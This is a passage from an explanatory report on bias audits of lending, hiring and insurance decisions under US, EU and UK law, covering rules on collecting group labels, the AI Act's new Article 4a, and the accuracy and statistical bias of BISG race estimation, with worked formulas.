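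The Fair Housing Act rarely applies to car loans, credit cards, student loans and personal loans, and Regulation B forbids lenders to collect group labels for them. Regulators used to estimate race instead, as in the 2013 case against the car lender Ally, but the federal liability that justified the effort is now gone. Black and colleagues heard about a bank that reviewed its models only because of the legal risk. If other lenders think the same way, some audits of these loans will stop.

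State law may lead other lenders to keep testing. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which sympathises with the rule, warns lenders operating in several states that much of the disparate-impact risk has moved to the states. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* points to New Jersey's disparate-impact rules and to a Massachusetts settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state's attorney general had accused Earnest of failing to test its AI underwriting models for disparate impact, and the company agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million. A nationwide lender has to meet the strictest of these standards somewhere, and may find one testing process cheaper than several. A small lender in a state with no such law has little reason to test.

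Even lenders that welcomed the rule wanted to keep testing, and some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still use proxies to estimate the demographic make-up of their applicants. The agency declined, writing that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to advise on other laws. No federal rule forbids the estimates, but lenders no longer have a regulator willing to endorse the practice.

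### Hiring

Federal law does not ban employers from asking applicants about their race or sex. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in employment, and since 1991 its text has expressly covered disparate impact, so only Congress or the courts could remove it. Employers commonly invite applicants to state their race and sex on a separate form and keep the answers from whoever makes the decision. This separation matters because a rejected applicant can use an employer's unjustified question about race as evidence of intent to discriminate. Audits of hiring tools seldom cover disability because the Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about it before making an offer, apart from voluntary questions in support of affirmative action.

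New York City goes further and requires audits. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If the 1,000 loan applicants had been job candidates, group B's impact ratio would be 45/65, or 0.69. For tools that produce a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio.

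Guidance from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not allow auditors to use inferred or imputed demographic data, which rules out methods such as BISG, the standard way to estimate race in lending. Applicants whose group is unknown are excluded from the calculation, and the published summary must state how many there were. If the historical data are too sparse for a statistically meaningful audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain where they came from. An auditor may also leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data but must give a reason.

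The argument for this policy is that nobody is given a racial label they did not choose, and that readers can see how many people the ratio leaves out. But a summary that reports a ratio of 0.95 and several thousand applicants whose group is unknown complies with the law, even though it does not show how the tool treated those applicants.

### Colorado's draft for insurers

A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected characteristics. A 2023 regulation under that law requires life insurers to govern and document their use of such data, but does not prescribe how to estimate anyone's race. A separate draft on testing, published that September by the state's insurance regulator, would have required life insurers to estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity with a version of BISG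 that adds first names, and then compare approvals and prices between groups. Insurers that found a statistically significant difference of at least five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in price, would have had to look for the variables responsible. The proposal was still a draft two years later.

The two policies suit different conditions. An employer can ask job candidates for their group on the form they already fill in. An insurer checking decisions from past years would have to write to people it may have turned down, and few would answer. New York leaves out people whose group is unknown to keep its labels accurate. The Colorado draft counted everybody, although some of the labels would be wrong.

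### Is it legal to correct what an audit finds?

The most direct way to correct a gap found in an audit, setting a different threshold for each group, is often illegal in the US. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In lending, the commentary to Regulation B allows a statistical scoring system to use age under certain conditions, but no other protected characteristic. This also rules out the race- and gender-aware model that Coots and colleagues built, so a lender may know that its blind model overcharges women and still not be allowed to use gender as an input.

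Subtler corrections leave race out of the model and use it only in development, for instance to choose the model with the smallest gap among several that predict equally well. This choice raises fears, which go back to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), that a court would call it intentional discrimination too. In that case, New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones, and the white firefighters who lost their promotions sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that an employer may take such a step only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The fears grew in 2023, when the Court struck down race-conscious university admissions.

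The CFPB takes up this argument in its 2026 rule. It contends that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to examine their policies by race and then change the outcomes, and that this is racial balancing, which the Constitution's equal protection guarantee forbids. Critics reply that the admissions case was not about disparate impact, that lending to one person doesn't usually mean turning down another, and that the CFPB's proposal gave no example of a lender balancing by race. The lack of an example is a fair criticism, but the legal risk still affects lenders' behaviour, because compliance lawyers have to advise on what a court might do.

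Removing the effects test may even make corrections riskier. The defence that *Ricci* left open depends on a real threat of disparate-impact liability, and for a car loan ECOA no longer creates that threat, at least in the CFPB's reading. A lender would have to rely on state law instead. The new commentary also covers neutral criteria chosen to advantage a group, so a lender that drops an input to raise approvals for Black applicants could face a complaint from applicants outside that group.

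Measuring a gap between groups is legally safer than adjusting decisions by group, since counting approvals changes nobody's decision. Comparing candidate models before launch falls somewhere between the two. The majority in *Ricci* wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. Choosing between models that have not yet been used on anyone looks more like that than like cancelling an exam people have already passed. But *Ricci* was an employment case and does not settle the question for lenders.

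## When may an auditor in Europe use data on ethnicity or health?

European Union rules on recording group labels depend on the kind of data, whereas US rules depend on the industry. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nearly every organisation that handles information about identifiable people, whatever its industry. Article 9 generally forbids processing special category data. These are data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing includes collecting, storing and analysing, so an auditor can break the rule without showing the data to anybody. The fine can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

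Sex and age are not special categories under the GDPR. Van Bekkum (2024) points out in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that EU directives against discrimination protect six characteristics, four of which are also special categories: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. An auditor may use sex and age under the GDPR's ordinary rules, which require a legal basis, a stated purpose and no more data than the purpose needs. A European car lender can therefore check its approvals by sex, while an American one generally may not ask applicants their sex. Nationality is not a special category either, and Amsterdam used it to test its welfare model.

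An employer may worry that its software wrongly rejects applicants from some ethnic groups, but the employer often doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity, and the GDPR in principle forbids it to find out (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*).

### Consent and public interest

Article 9 has ten exceptions, and an auditor would probably try explicit consent first. The GDPR recognises consent only if people give it freely. A job applicant who suspects that withholding the data will count against them cannot consent freely, and neither can someone asking a city for welfare. People can also withdraw their consent later. According to van Bekkum, in many situations an organisation cannot get valid consent, and the GDPR then in effect bans it from using the data to look for bias.

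Another exception covers processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Preventing discrimination is surely such an interest, but an organisation can rely on the exception only if an EU or national law provides for it. That law must be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain specific safeguards. When he wrote, van Bekkum knew of no national law that let organisations process special category data to remove bias from AI systems. Several of the remaining exceptions, such as those for employment law and research, also require a law to be passed first.

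### Guessing someone's ethnicity counts too

US lenders who may not ask about race estimate it from surnames and addresses. A European auditor who tried the same would probably still need an exception, because the EU's Court of Justice reads Article 9 of the GDPR broadly. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the Court held that Article 9 covers data that reveal a special category indirectly, through comparison or deduction. The head of a publicly funded body in Lithuania had refused to file a declaration of interests, part of which the authorities would have published online, including his partner's name. Article 9 does not list partners' names, but a reader can deduce a person's sexual orientation from them.

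Two later rulings make it harder to argue that a guess is too uncertain to fall under the ban. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court said that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else, because a certain degree of probability was enough. An estimate that a borrower has a 70% chance of belonging to a particular ethnic group seems comparable.

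The Court has not said when ordinary records count as special category data. Most surnames hint at ethnic origin, and if every hint counted, every customer list in Europe would contain such data. An auditor who deliberately uses surnames to estimate ethnicity is processing special category data on any plausible reading, but one who uses a single broad fact, such as country of birth, has a better argument that Article 9 does not apply. In *Jyske Finans*, a 2017 discrimination case, the Court held that no single criterion determines ethnic origin and that a person's country of birth was not enough to establish it. However, that case concerned a different law, and it is unclear whether the Court would reason the same way under Article 9.

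### Article 4a of the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since July 2026, the article has let organisations process special category data to detect and correct bias. It provides the basis in EU law that the GDPR's public-interest exception requires.

The AI Act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, from a deployer, which uses it. If the bank in the loan example bought its model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that built its own model would be both. The Act classifies some systems as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and policing.

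Article 4a's first paragraph is for providers of high-risk systems. They have a separate duty, in Article 10, to examine the data with which they train and test a system for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. They may use special category data for this only as far as it is "strictly necessary", and only if they meet six conditions:

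1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits restrict any reuse of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. Only authorised people bound to confidentiality have access, and the provider controls and documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
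5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it strictly needed special category data and why other data would not have served.

The phrase "strictly necessary" comes from the Court's case law on data protection, and the Court applies it rigorously. In *Schecke* (2010), a case about publishing the names of people who received farm subsidies, the Court found publication unnecessary because legislators could have chosen a less intrusive measure that still worked. Van Bekkum concludes that an organisation looking for bias must define precisely which bias it is looking for and how the data will help. It must also prefer methods that need less sensitive data, such as testing a sample instead of every record. Finally, it should not keep the data for long, since the risk of a leak grows with time.

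For the bank's software company, this means that "we want to check for fairness" is not enough. It would have to name a measure, such as the true-positive gap between ethnic groups, and calculate how many borrowers it needs to estimate that gap. Asking all 1,000 applicants when a few hundred answers would suffice arguably fails the test. The first condition is also circular, because a company needs a sample of real people with their real ethnicity to produce realistic synthetic data (artificial records that statistically resemble real ones). It may therefore need the exception even to avoid using it. Van Bekkum also lists proxies among the methods that use less sensitive data, but after the Court's rulings the guesses they produce are probably special category data themselves.

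The deletion rule limits which corrections are possible. A company can use the labels to repair its training data or choose between models and then delete them. It can't easily set a different threshold for each group, because it would have to keep using ethnicity data for as long as the system ran. Deletion also makes a second audit expensive, because an organisation that wanted to retest a corrected model, as Amsterdam did, would have to collect ethnicity data again.

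### Who else may look for bias

The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same strict test and six conditions, and the bias must again be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which Article 4a replaced, would have allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process the data. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation deleted it six days before that date. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November 2025, would have widened the group allowed to process the data and relaxed the test for doing so. Parliament and the governments in the Council accepted the wider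 group but restored the stricter test.

| | Former Article 10(5) | Commission's proposal | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may process | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models | Providers and deployers of all AI systems and models |
| Test for providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary | Necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Test for everybody else | No permission | Necessary and proportionate | Strictly necessary |
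| Duty on everybody else to look for bias | None | Unclear | None, expressly |

The extension matters most for systems already in use. Van Bekkum observes that a Greek software company renting a hiring tool to a Dutch employer knows little about the people who apply there. The old rule gave the employer no permission to collect applicants' ethnicity. For the provider, it covered only biases in the development data, not those arising from the algorithm itself or from its use in a new setting. The first paragraph of Article 4a keeps this limit, but the second does not. Read literally, the Article means that the Dutch employer may examine the tool's actual decisions, while the Greek company may look only at its datasets. Guidance or a court may soften this odd result.

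The Dutch dating app Breeze, which Van Bekkum describes, illustrates why some people wanted the wider rule. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the company was allowed, and even obliged, to adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. But dating apps are not high-risk systems, so no exception let the company collect users' ethnicity to measure the discrimination. Under Article 4a it may now do so if it meets the conditions.

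Article 4a applies only to providers and deployers, so a journalist, a university or a campaign group cannot rely on it. It also covers only AI systems, and the AI Act's definition probably excludes many simple programs with handwritten rules. It does not cover human decisions either. If a city wants to know whether its welfare model treats ethnic groups more fairly than its caseworkers do, it could collect data on ethnicity under Article 4a to test the model, but would need another exception to test the caseworkers.

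### A permission without a duty

The second paragraph ends by stating that it "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias. A bank that buys its scoring model is therefore allowed, but not required, to check it for bias by ethnicity. Lawyers who fear the results will end up in court would often advise against checking. EU law holds organisations liable for indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, but a claimant needs evidence of the harm, and an organisation that never measures bias does not produce that evidence.

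The missing duty also makes it harder to comply with the GDPR. Besides an exception from Article 9, an organisation needs one of the legal bases in Article 6, which apply to all personal data. Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis, because Article 10 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to examine their data. Nobody who relies on the second paragraph has that obligation. A private company would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests instead, and then it must tell people what it is doing and let them object. If many object, the sample may no longer represent the applicants. Public authorities can't use legitimate interests as a basis for their official tasks and would need a public task laid down in law.

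*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) had warned about this in January. The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS supervises the EU's own institutions. They objected to the Commission's wording that the permission "may apply" to other organisations, because the GDPR requires a clear legal basis. They asked legislators to say so explicitly if they meant to extend the duty to look for bias. Legislators made clear that they did not, which left the other organisations with the weaker legal bases.

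### The bar on other parties

The fourth condition bars other parties from receiving or accessing the labels. This protects people whose ethnicity or health an organisation records, but it can conflict with independent auditing. New York City, for example, requires an outside auditor for hiring tools. A Dutch employer that collected applicants' ethnicity under Article 4a and sent the file to an outside auditor would apparently break the condition.

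A lawyer could argue that a hired auditor is not an "other party". The GDPR's definition of a third party excludes processors, which handle data on an organisation's behalf and under its instructions, and an auditor might sign a contract as a processor. But the AI Act uses the term "other party" without defining it, and an auditor who takes instructions from the client on how to handle the data gives up some independence. The safer route is for the client to run the auditor's tests itself and release only totals, as Amsterdam did with tests from reporters at Lighthouse Reports.

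The condition also stops the provider and the deployer from pooling labels. The Greek software company and the Dutch employer may now each collect them, but can't share them with each other, even though the company understands the model and the employer knows the applicants. Van Bekkum reads the condition as allowing data from outside, such as anonymised figures from a national statistics office that collected them lawfully. He also suggests that a trusted third party could hold the labels, which would avoid some of the difficulty, though encrypted methods would avoid more of it.

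### For and against the wider rule

The European Parliament and Council justify the extension by arguing that unmeasured bias can also do harm in systems outside the high-risk list. Their example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences and so keeps certain groups from a public service. This matters particularly to disabled people, because bias against them cannot be measured without health data. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) warns that biased AI can harm them.

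The data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, supported the extension in principle, although their job is to defend Article 9. They reasoned that testing a system for bias puts at risk the people whose data is used, but that a biased system may harm far more people once it is on the market. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. Because they worried about abuse, they asked for the strict test, a limit to biases serious enough to justify the intrusion, and examples in the text. The article includes the strict test, one example, and a limit to certain types of bias, but no separate threshold of seriousness.

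*The AI Omnibus* (2026), which the digital rights network EDRi wrote with Amnesty International, Access Now and others, opposed the whole regulation. It argued that Article 4a would make sensitive data a normal part of building and running AI systems, when the law meant its use to be exceptional. It also argued that pseudonymisation offers weak protection, because recent AI tools can easily identify the people behind the codes. Its third objection was that systems outside the high-risk list escape most of the AI Act's requirements, so regulators would struggle to notice when an organisation misuses the data.

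The third objection is the strongest. The authorities that enforce the GDPR keep their powers over these systems, but an organisation that relies on Article 4a doesn't have to notify them. It only has to keep internal records, which a regulator would see after it had a reason to ask. The objection about pseudonymisation matters less, because the article also requires access controls and deletion, and a small sample kept for a few weeks is a poor target for attackers. Whether using sensitive data becomes normal depends on how many organisations choose to look for bias. If Article 4a fails, the reason may well be that so few organisations use it.

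### When the duties begin

The permission is available now. The duty to examine data for bias, which would give providers a strong reason to use it, comes later. It was due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the amending regulation postponed it to fixed dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, including employment, education, credit and public benefits;
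- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment under EU law, such as medical devices.

The European Parliament and Council explain that they let Article 4a apply earlier so that providers could prepare. Until the duty starts, though, these providers may have trouble relying on a legal obligation as their basis under Article 6, and some will never have such an obligation. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. EDRi points out that the exemption rewards companies for launching before the deadline. A hiring tool on sale by November 2027 could stay in use for years without its maker having to check the training data for bias.

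### The proposal to change the GDPR itself

In November 2025 the Commission published a second proposal, often called the Data Omnibus, that would amend the GDPR directly. It would add an exemption from Article 9 for AI development. According to *AI Act 2.0*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the exemption would cover residual special category data, which remain in a dataset despite measures to keep them out. For example, an organisation that has scraped millions of web pages may be unable to remove every mention of people's illnesses and religions.

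This would do little for an auditor, who wants to collect ethnicity data deliberately. The proposal has also met more resistance than Article 4a did. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the two bodies raised serious concerns in February 2026 about its changes to data protection law. In June it had still not become law. EDRi fears that the two reforms together will make the use of sensitive data routine in AI systems. For now Article 9 is unchanged, and Article 4a is the only part of the package on special category data that has passed.

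### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR's text, including Article 9, after it left the EU, but it had already passed the kind of national law that van Bekkum could not find elsewhere. Paragraph 8 of Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 allows an organisation to process data on racial or ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation without consent if it needs the data to check whether people in different groups have equal opportunities or receive equal treatment. The purpose of the check must be to promote or maintain that equality.

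An organisation can't use this condition to make decisions about a particular person, so the condition could not support a separate threshold for each ethnic group. It also can't use the condition where the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. Anyone may write to the organisation and tell it to stop using their data for this purpose, and it must stop within a reasonable time. The organisation also needs a policy document that explains how it complies with data protection principles and how long it keeps the data.

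The British condition is easier to use than Article 4a. It covers human decisions as well as AI, requires the processing to be necessary rather than strictly necessary, and doesn't forbid the organisation from sharing the labels with an outside auditor, although the ordinary rules on security and contracts still apply. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the main recent reform of British data protection law, left the condition in place. The Act also lets ministers add special categories, and it relaxed the rules on fully automated decisions except those that rely on special category data.

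The UK's more permissive law lets the Department for Work and Pensions test its fraud model using claimants' answers to its equality questions, but too few claimants answered to provide the labels needed.

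## How well can race be inferred from names and addresses?

US lenders usually estimate race with BISG, which combines a person's surname and address with two sets of census tables. It began as a way to study racial gaps in health care, and regulators, political scientists and advertising platforms later adopted it.

### The formula

One census table gives, for each common surname, the share of people with that name who belong to each racial or ethnic group. The other gives the number of people from each group who live in each area. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022), which compares BISG with machine-learning methods, explains that dividing this number by the group's national total gives the share of the group that lives in the area.

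Write r for the group, s for the surname and g for the area. Bayes' rule starts from what the surname reveals and updates it with the address:

$$\Pr(r \mid s,g)=\frac{\Pr(r\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r,s)}{\sum_{r'}\Pr(r'\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r',s)}$$

Nobody publishes the second factor, which would be something like the share of Black people named Harris who live in one part of Atlanta. BISG therefore assumes that surname and place are independent given race. Among Black Americans, in other words, the Harrises live in the same places as everybody else. The unknown factor then shrinks to one the census does publish:

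$$\Pr(r \mid s,g)=\frac{\Pr(r\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}\Pr(r'\mid s)\,\Pr(g\mid r')}$$

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and that an area houses 0.004% of all Black Americans and 0.001% of all White Americans. The probability that a resident with this surname is Black is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.004}{0.5\times 0.004+0.5\times 0.001}=0.8$$

The answer depends only on the four-to-one ratio, so it would be the same for any area that houses four times as large a share of Black Americans as of White Americans.

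An area where a Black American is four times as likely to live as a White American need not be mostly Black. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by roughly five to one, so the area would have about five White residents for every four Black ones. A resident whose surname is split evenly between the two groups nationally still has a 0.8 probability of being Black, because a Black person is about five times as likely as a White person to have that surname. An analyst who mistakenly put the area's racial mix into the formula would count the national proportions twice and get 0.44.

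The independence assumption is often false. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that relatives share surnames and tend to live near each other. Most of the benefit of using addresses comes from knowing the ZIP code, though matching people to their census block, the smallest census area, works best.

### First names and better census data

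A variant called BIFSG also uses first names, multiplying by the share of each group that has a given first name. If the person in the example has a first name three times as common among Black Americans as among White ones, the odds that the person is Black rather than White rise from 4:1 to 12:1, and the probability from 0.8 to 0.92. Some versions add middle names in the same way. Each addition requires another independence assumption. For first names, the assumption is that they are unrelated to surnames and addresses among people of the same race.

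The census often undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). The Census Bureau publishes figures only for surnames that at least 100 people have, so Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) must rely on the address alone for everyone else. If the census surname or location table shows zero people of a given race, BISG gives that race a probability of zero, whatever the other table contains.

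*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) reviews several corrections. A 2022 version by Imai and colleagues allows for errors in the census counts. Other corrections add names to the surname list from the voter files of southern states, where voters report their own race, or predict the race of people with rare names from common names that look similar. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, used the 2022 version with its larger name lists because California does not record voters' race.

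In *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023), Greengard and Gelman address the independence assumption by adjusting the estimates until they agree with voter-file counts of how many people with each surname live in each place. They found that ordinary BISG is consistently least accurate, relative to group size, for small groups.

Chasalow and colleagues do without the surname table. They start with a list of typical names for each group, which a language model can write, and use it to sort all names into clusters. The list alone is a poor guide to race. For example, their model's list of Asian surnames included Lee, but most Florida voters called Lee are White or Black. So they work out each cluster's racial make-up from where its members live. Suppose a cluster contains 9% of the people in an area that is 80% group a and 20% group b, and 6% of the people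 in an area with the reverse mix. The only shares that fit both areas are 10% of group a and 5% of group b. With at least as many areas as groups, and enough variety in their mixes, the same arithmetic works for any number of groups. In tests on Florida and North Carolina voters, the method was about as accurate as BISG.

### Accuracy by group

Some southern states ask voters their race when they register, so researchers can compare BISG's predictions with people's own answers. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on a rival method, reports that BISG was wrong for 15.1% of Florida voters. But an error rate for the whole electorate mostly reflects how well a method does on White voters. In the North Carolina data that Xin and colleagues used, labelling everyone White would have been correct 67% of the time.

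Samples with equal numbers from each group give a clearer picture. Dasanaike, a political scientist at Harvard, drew 2,500 White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters from each of two states. The table shows the percentage of each group that BISG labelled correctly when it assigned every voter to the likeliest group. The surname-only figures come from Dasanaike's *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), and those that add first and middle names come from the expanded version of that paper, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026).

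| Voter's own answer | Florida, surname only | Florida, with first and middle names | North Carolina, surname only | North Carolina, with first and middle names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8 | 91.5 | 85.0 | 92.9 |
| Black | 48.8 | 67.0 | 53.1 | 65.2 |
| Hispanic | 88.8 | 93.1 | 77.0 | 81.2 |
| Asian | 48.5 | 60.4 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| All four | 68.2 | 78.0 | 68.9 | 78.4 |

Without first names, BISG missed about half of Black voters. Black and White Americans share many surnames, so the method relies heavily on addresses to tell them apart. Dasanaike used whole counties as areas, and smaller areas would probably have given better results, but first names clearly help.

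Xin and colleagues tested the version with first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, using ZIP-code areas. They found that 73.9% of the voters it labelled Black were Black, and they call this figure accuracy. The method correctly labelled 65% of the voters who called themselves Black, against 91% of White voters. It labelled 140,072 Black voters as White and 82,036 White voters as Black, so it counted 12% fewer Black voters than there were. It correctly labelled 13% of people in the "other" category, which includes everybody outside the four large groups.

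A 2024 study by Argyle and Barber also found that BISG is more likely to label minority voters as White if they live in affluent, educated neighbourhoods, and Dasanaike found the same pattern among Black and Hispanic voters. A Black professional in a mostly White suburb, for example, tends to be labelled White. This is a problem for lending audits because affluent people are also more likely to get loans, so the method's mistakes are correlated with the decisions being audited. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) notes that the method is also less reliable for people who change their surname after marrying someone of another race.

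### The Ally case

In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department brought the best-known case built on BISG, against Ally, which financed car loans through more than 12,000 dealerships. Ally set an interest rate based on the borrower's risk, and the dealer could change it when closing the deal (Washington Times, 2013). The agencies found that dealers had added larger markups for Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers than for similar White ones.

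In *Prepared Remarks of Director Richard Cordray on the Ally Enforcement Action*, the CFPB's then-director said that more than 235,000 minority borrowers had been harmed. Ally agreed to pay them $80 million and to pay a further $18 million in penalties. The Justice Department called it the largest settlement ever over discrimination in car loans. In the CFPB (2013) consent order, Ally neither admitted nor denied the findings.

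The agencies had no group labels for car loans, so they estimated them with BISG. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee criticized the estimates in two staff reports. The first, in November 2015, drew on internal CFPB documents and called the method "prone to significant error", according to Legal Newsline's *U.S. House committee report slams CFPB for campaign against vehicle finance companies*. It cited a study by the consultancy Charles River Associates, and Auto Dealer Today's *House Committee Report Takes Aim at CFPB’s Proxy Methodology* (2015) reported that a trade association of lenders had commissioned the study. The second report complained that the CFPB had relied on these statistics instead of showing actual discrimination.

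That complaint is partly about law. Regulation B still recognised disparate impact in 2013, so the agencies did not have to prove intent. Whether BISG measured the gap correctly is a separate, empirical question.

Goodwin's *House Republicans Level Another Blow at CFPB's Auto-Lending Policies* (2016), a law firm's blog post, reports that the committee's chairman, Jeb Hensarling, also wanted the CFPB to stop paying out the $80 million until it had verified who was eligible. Deciding whom to pay is harder than estimating an average gap. The estimate can be accurate despite many mistakes about individuals if they cancel out, but each cheque goes to one person, and one in five borrowers with a 0.8 probability of being Black is not Black.

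Mortgage lenders record race, so researchers can compare a gap based on BISG with the true one. The Charles River study, by Baines and Courchane, and a 2018 study by Zhang both found that BISG exaggerated gaps. But Xin and colleagues also cite work that found the opposite. Voicu, who devised the version with first names, found in 2018 that estimated gaps could be too small, depending on how the analyst used the probabilities, and a 2024 study of loan approvals found that they were. The direction of the error depends on the estimate and on how race, place and decisions are related.

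### Two ways to get a gap from probabilities

Auditors commonly estimate the approval gap in two ways. For a thresholded estimate, the auditor assigns each person to a group if their probability of membership exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5, drops anyone who doesn't exceed it for any group, and compares approval rates as if the assigned labels were real. For a weighted estimate, the auditor counts each person in every group in proportion to the probabilities. Someone with a 0.8 probability of belonging to group a and a 0.2 probability of belonging to group b counts as 0.8 of a person in a and 0.2 in b.

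In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) proposed the weighted estimate and analyzed the errors of both. An example with two areas of 100 people each shows what can go wrong. The proxy uses only the area, and gives everyone in area 1 a 0.8 probability of belonging to group a and everyone in area 2 a 0.2 probability.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 80 people, 50% approved | 20 people, 60% approved |
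| Group b | 20 people, 70% approved | 80 people, 80% approved |
| Everyone | 100 people, 54% approved | 100 people, 76% approved |

The lender approved 52 of the 100 people in group a and 78 of the 100 in group b, so an auditor who knew each person's group would measure a gap of 26 percentage points in favour of b.

The thresholded estimate puts all of area 1 in group a and all of area 2 in group b, so the estimated gap is 76% − 54%, or 22 points. The weighted estimate is 0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 76% = 58.4% for group a and 0.2 × 54% + 0.8 × 76% = 71.6% for group b. The estimated gap is then 13.2 points, about half the true gap.

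### Why the weighted estimate misses

Let D be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, let I be 1 for members of a and 0 for members of b, and let p(z) be the probability of membership in a for people with proxy value z. People who share a proxy value form a cell, like the residents of one area here. The definition of covariance gives, within each cell,

$$E[I D \mid z]=p(z)\,E[D\mid z]+\mathrm{Cov}(I,D\mid z)$$

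Average this over all cells and divide by Pr(A=a), the share of people who belong to a. The left side becomes the true approval rate of group a, and the first term on the right becomes its weighted estimate. The weighted estimate is therefore off by the remaining term:

$$\hat\mu_W(a)-\mu(a)=-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(I,D\mid Z)]}{\Pr(A=a)}$$

For group b the covariance has the opposite sign. Subtracting the error for b from the error for a gives the error in the gap, measured as a's approval rate minus b's:

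$$\hat\delta_W-\delta=-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(I,D\mid Z)]}{\Pr(A=a)\,\Pr(A=b)}$$

Within a cell, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' approval rates. It is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.032 in area 1, and the same in area 2. Dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 and changing the sign gives an error of +12.8 points. The estimated gap is therefore −13.2 points instead of the true −26 (negative because group b is approved more often).

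The weighted estimate is exact only if people with the same proxy value have the same chance of approval, on average, whatever their race. If a lender favours White applicants over their Black neighbours, the estimate spreads part of that advantage over both groups and understates the gap, so it can miss one of the things an auditor most wants to find. If the group with the lower overall approval rate is approved more often than its neighbours of other races, the estimate overstates the gap.

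Chen and colleagues point out that the condition always holds when the proxy uses all of the model's inputs to predict race. The model's decision depends only on those inputs, so people with the same proxy value must receive the same decision. A lender could in principle build such a proxy for its own model. BISG does not meet the condition, because it uses only a surname and an address, while a credit model also uses income and debts.

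### Why the thresholded estimate misses

Labelling people causes two errors: the labelled group includes some outsiders and leaves out some members. Let e be the share of people labelled a who really belong to b, and m the share of a's members whom the label misses. Write H for the approval rate of the members it finds, W for that of the outsiders it includes, and M for that of the members it misses. The labelled group's approval rate is (1 − e)H + eW, and the true rate is (1 − m)H + mM. Subtracting gives

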